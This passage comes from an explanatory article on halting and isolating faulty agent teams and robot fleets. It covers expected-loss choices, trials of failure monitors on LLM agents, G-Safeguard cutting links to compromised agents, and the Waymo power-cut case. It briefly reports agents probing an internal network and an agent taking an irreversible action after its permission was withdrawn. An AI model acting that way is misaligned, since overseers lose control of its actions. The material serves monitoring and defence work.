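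Stopping a system in the wrong place or at the wrong time can create a new hazard. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it. A team of language-model agents that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some records in both databases and others in neither, so it should finish or undo the current transfer before it stops.

Engineers of automated vehicles call the safe state a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. He writes that a car arguably doesn't belong in the category of vehicles that can manage without a person if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop. Stopping may also be unsafe when many cars do it at once, even if it is safe for one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk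 in emergencies* (2025) describes how hundreds of frozen robotaxis could become obstacles during an earthquake, flood or fire.

### Choosing by expected loss

Suppose the operator of the delivery robots believes that the fault lies in A with probability 0.6, in B with probability 0.3 and in C with probability 0.1. Isolating one robot costs 1, isolating two costs 2, and stopping all three costs 5, because deliveries then cease altogether. If the operator misses the source, the fault causes a further loss of $L$. The expected loss from isolating a set of robots $S$ is

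$$c(S) + L \cdot P(\text{source not in } S),$$

where $c(S)$ is the cost of the isolation.

| Action | Cost | Chance of missing the source | Expected loss, L = 10 | Expected loss, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| Isolate A | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 41 |
| Isolate A and B | 2 | 0.1 | **3** | 12 |
| Stop all three | 5 | 0 | 5 | **5** |

With $L = 10$, the operator should isolate both A and B rather than only the one more likely to be faulty, even though at least one of them is healthy. With $L = 100$, a 10 percent chance that the fault is in C is enough to justify stopping everything.

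The operator needs only a rough value for $L$. Isolating B as well as A adds a certain loss of 1 and removes a 0.3 chance of losing $L$, so it is worthwhile once $L$ exceeds about 3.3. Stopping C as well adds a further loss of 3 and removes a 0.1 chance of losing $L$, so it is worthwhile once $L$ exceeds 30. Isolating A and B is the best choice for any $L$ between those values.

The operator can use the same figures to decide how long to wait for a diagnosis. If the operator knew the source for certain, isolating it would cause a loss of 1. Knowing the source would therefore reduce the loss by 3 − 1 = 2 when $L = 10$, and by 5 − 1 = 4 when $L = 100$. If the fault causes a loss of 1 every minute, the operator should wait no more than two minutes in the first case and four in the second. It's usually better to isolate A and B immediately and release the healthy one later.

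The calculation assumes that the alarm is real and that one of the robots is the source. If only 1 alarm in 63 is real, as with the earlier team that took 10,000 steps a day, then even with $L = 100$ the expected loss is about 1.6 for doing nothing, almost the same for isolating A, and still 5 for stopping everything. An alarm like that justifies a quick check before anyone isolates a robot.

The cause may also lie outside all three robots, for example in their shared map. If the operator gives this a probability of 0.2 and reduces the three robots' probabilities in proportion, the expected loss from isolating A and B rises from 3 to 4.8 when $L = 10$, while the loss from a full stop stays at 5. A full stop therefore becomes a better option when the operator is less sure where the fault lies, provided that the team has a safe state.

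### Trials of acting on alarms

Accurately predicting that an agent will fail does not guarantee a better outcome. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with and without a monitor on the same tasks. The monitor was a small language model that predicted during each run whether the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for the monitor's overconfidence.

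The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best of these four variants. HotPotQA asks questions that require several documents, GAIA tests general assistant tasks, and ALFWorld tests household chores in a simulator.

| Model behind the agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | −2.3 | −4.4 | +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | −25.5 | −30.0 | +0.5 |

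(The paper lists −4.4 for GLM-4.7 on GAIA, but its success rates of 34.4 and 31.1 percent give −3.3.)

The monitor helped only on ALFWorld, where agents without it succeeded in 6 to 16 percent of tasks. Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple account of gains and losses. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention repairs, and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

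$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. Intervention repaired about 12 percent of the failures and spoiled about 56 percent of the successes. The agent's failure rate was therefore above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82 percent. Out of every 100 tasks, intervention would repair about 11 and spoil about 6. If an agent with the same $r$ and $d$ failed only 40 percent of its tasks, intervention would lower its success rate by 29 percentage points.

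Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching on such a monitor. The pilot's estimates will be rough, since $d$ comes from very few runs when an agent rarely succeeds. The 2.8-point gain in the full trial (p = 0.014) also warrants caution, because it is the best result from four variants.

An accurate monitor can spoil many runs, probably in part because it checks each run repeatedly, so even a low rate of false alarms per step interrupts many sound runs. The interruption itself also seems to cause much of the harm. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57 percent of the time without intervention, 51 percent with the monitor, and 49 percent when the researchers intervened equally often at random steps. With 100 questions, the 2-point difference between the monitor and random intervention is too small to show that the monitor's timing was better than chance.

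Better prediction of failures would help only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect monitor, which interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail, would gain 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain 7 to 11 points. This second method also assumes perfection, in the judge that picks the result, and it suits only tasks that a team can safely repeat.

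Restarting a run has a different weakness, which is that the second attempt may face the same obstacle. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) separates three reasons why coding agents fail. A task that is too hard for the available models should go to a person, a weak model should be replaced with a stronger one, and a run that failed through bad luck should be tried again.

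In one hypothetical example, an agent solves 90 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. An alarm that flagged every hard task and no easy ones would catch 90 percent of the failures. But restarting every flagged run would leave the success rate unchanged, because a second attempt at a hard task also succeeds 10 percent of the time.

Shi and Assunção compared ways to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Among runs still going after 20 steps, predictors that read the agent's work so far had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same task reached 0.92. After they controlled for task difficulty and model ability, the predictors added nothing measurable. In an earlier system that they cite, restarting from scratch after an alarm raised the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

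The savings in computing are larger. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6 to 20.4 percent fewer tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. These savings may give an operator good reason to abandon runs early, even if the team of agents succeeds no more often.

The evidence from teams is more encouraging, but it concerns deliberate attacks. G-Safeguard, one of the detectors in Ma and colleagues' benchmark, can also block messages from the agents it flags. After each round of messages, it removes the outgoing links of any agent that an attacker seems to have compromised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *G-Safeguard* with agents that spread false information, misused tools or had false records in their memory.

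In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions. The attack's success rate rose from 29 percent at the start to 46 percent by the third round. With the links cut, it was 27.5 percent in the third round, so the intervention prevented the increase but did little to reduce the initial effect. The benefit varied widely. Cutting links lowered the success rate of attacks through tools from 37 to 3 percent for the same model, but changed it by less than one point on maths problems with GPT-4o. These rates don't measure how much useful work a team loses when the monitor cuts off a healthy agent.

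Xie and colleagues' monitor for false claims had strong results, which fits the threshold rule. Almost none of their attacked teams produced clean results without the monitor, so it had few successes to spoil. The same monitor could spoil many more in a deployed team that usually succeeds.

The trials also support intervening at different times. Nearly all the harm that Vasudev and colleagues examined came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, so they advise against interrupting that early. In the agent teams that Xie and colleagues studied, however, an early correction left far less affected work to undo. One possible compromise is to let the agent continue but hold back its messages until a second check is complete.

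### Testing a diagnosis by intervening

Isolating an agent can harm the team even when the diagnosis is right. If robot A is isolated and halts in a narrow corridor, robot B has to halt behind it, so isolating one robot takes two out of service. If an operator isolates the verifier in a language-model team, the remaining agents may keep publishing unchecked output. The expected-loss calculation should include such effects.

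A well-chosen intervention also provides evidence about the cause. Suppose the operator isolates A and watches B. If A is the source, B's scores return to normal with probability 0.9. If the source is B or C, they do so with probability 0.1. When B recovers, the probability that A is the source rises from 0.6 to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93.$$

With $L = 10$, isolating A alone is now the best action, with an expected loss of about 1.7, so B can keep running. If B doesn't recover, the probability for A falls to 0.14 and for B rises to 0.64.

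This test is flawed because B follows A. Halting A also removes the movement that B was tracking, so B's scores might return to normal even if the fault were in B. If they did so in 70 percent of such cases, B's recovery would raise the probability that the fault is in A only to 0.71. A better test would keep A moving and replace its faulty position reading with an accurate one. In a language-model team, the operator could likewise replace a suspected agent's figure with a verified one and leave everything else unchanged.

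Stopping all three robots would end the symptoms without revealing which robot caused them. An operator who needs a full stop for safety can still look for the cause afterwards by returning the robots to service one at a time. With language-model agents, the operator would need to try each change several times.

### Saving the state before a restart

A restart can destroy unsent messages, temporary files and an agent's working memory, as container resets destroyed parts of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case. Before restarting, the operator should copy each agent's memory and pending messages, the shared files, and the versions of the models and instructions. Investigators can later use that copy for counterfactual replay.

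The saved copies have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the operator saves the researcher's state just after it sends the revenue figure to the analyst, but saves the analyst's state just before the figure arrives. When the operator restores both, the researcher has already sent the figure, but the analyst never receives it. The operator can avoid this by pausing all the agents and recording any messages in transit.

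Restoring an earlier state does not undo actions taken outside the system. An agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice has no record of the payment and may pay again. The operator needs a separate list of completed payments, emails and other outside actions, and the agents need to check it before they act. A restored agent can also pick up the fault again from another agent or a shared store, so the operator has to clean those before reconnecting it.

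If the fault is doing serious harm, saving everything first may take too long. Blocking the agents' access to the outside world is often faster than shutting them down, and it leaves their state intact for copying.

### Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis each drive themselves rather than working as a team, but without any one car starting it, they all had problems at the same time.

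Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

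In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more and resumed driving on their own after over 96 percent of them. Not all the stops involved dark signals, since ordinary congestion could also hold a car for two minutes. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand.

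CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote staff are working at any time for the whole fleet. If each request takes one minute, they can answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, almost every car gets a prompt answer. At 80, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after 55 minutes 550 cars are waiting. The increase of a third in requests has then turned a short pause into a wait of about eight minutes, long enough for stopped cars to block a junction.

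Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, while CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Both could have happened. In either case, many cars depended on the same limited service, and each car that stopped was behaving as its designers intended. Smith notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another.

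Searching for the first faulty car would have helped little here, and isolating a few cars would have left the rest waiting. The total number of requests was a better warning sign than any single car's behaviour. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

The requests rose clearly above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Stopping every car where it stood would have left some in the junctions they were already blocking.

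In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings calls for backup remote operations for such mass failures. Crowded streets remained a problem after the improvements. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor then asked the state for new standards.

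### The people who review alarms

Human reviewers can become a bottleneck in any team that waits for their approval. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, base this warning on computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day. They report that 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts routinely miss important signals among the false alarms. Reviewing an agent's decision can take longer than reviewing a security alert, because the reviewer may need to understand a field such as lending rules or medicine.

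If reviewers can check only some of a day's alarms, they should check those with the highest expected loss first. A 50 percent chance of losing 10 has an expected loss of 5, and a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 20, so the second alarm should come first even though it is less likely to be real.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than low-stakes ones, such as an agent that summarises meetings. Automatic checks that use little computing can also run first, so that more intensive checks are needed only for suspicious cases. They cite Anthropic, which used this approach to cut the extra computing for one of its safety filters from 23 percent to about 1 percent. The first check still has to catch the serious cases.

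Operators also have to decide what an agent does when no reviewer responds. Waiting is reasonable for an agent that needs approval to publish a report, but a self-driving car in a junction needs a default action that gets it out of the way. The team should test that default with the reviewers unavailable, since an emergency may overload reviewers and agents at the same time.

### Authority to stop and to restart

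An alarm is of little use if the person who receives it can't act. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert about agents probing the internal network and advised that the run didn't have to stop. San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service a few minutes later, but Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggests that it didn't immediately tell the mayor. Waymo later apologised for how hard it had been for city agencies to reach it.

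California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order vehicles out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that a company must pass such an order to its fleet within two minutes.

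Regulators also need choices between doing nothing and stopping everything. When robotaxis from another company, Cruise, blocked emergency crews in 2023, the state's only formal option was to suspend or revoke a permit, according to a California State Assembly document. CDLLife reports that the new rules let the regulator limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in.

An operator's own staff should be able to stop the agents more easily than restart them. A person on call who stops the delivery robots by mistake costs the operator 5, while one who waits for a manager's permission may cost it 100. The restart can wait until someone has checked the saved records and tested the repair. Agents also have to obey a stop order in time. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes a failure mode in which an agent misjudges when a withdrawn permission takes effect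 and carries out an irreversible action. It is therefore safest to enforce a stop from outside the agents, for example by disabling their logins.

California's motor vehicle regulator used a partial stop on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that similar incidents occurred in May, and that the latest ones came after Waymo had taken corrective action. This time the restriction stays until Waymo shows the regulator that its corrections work.
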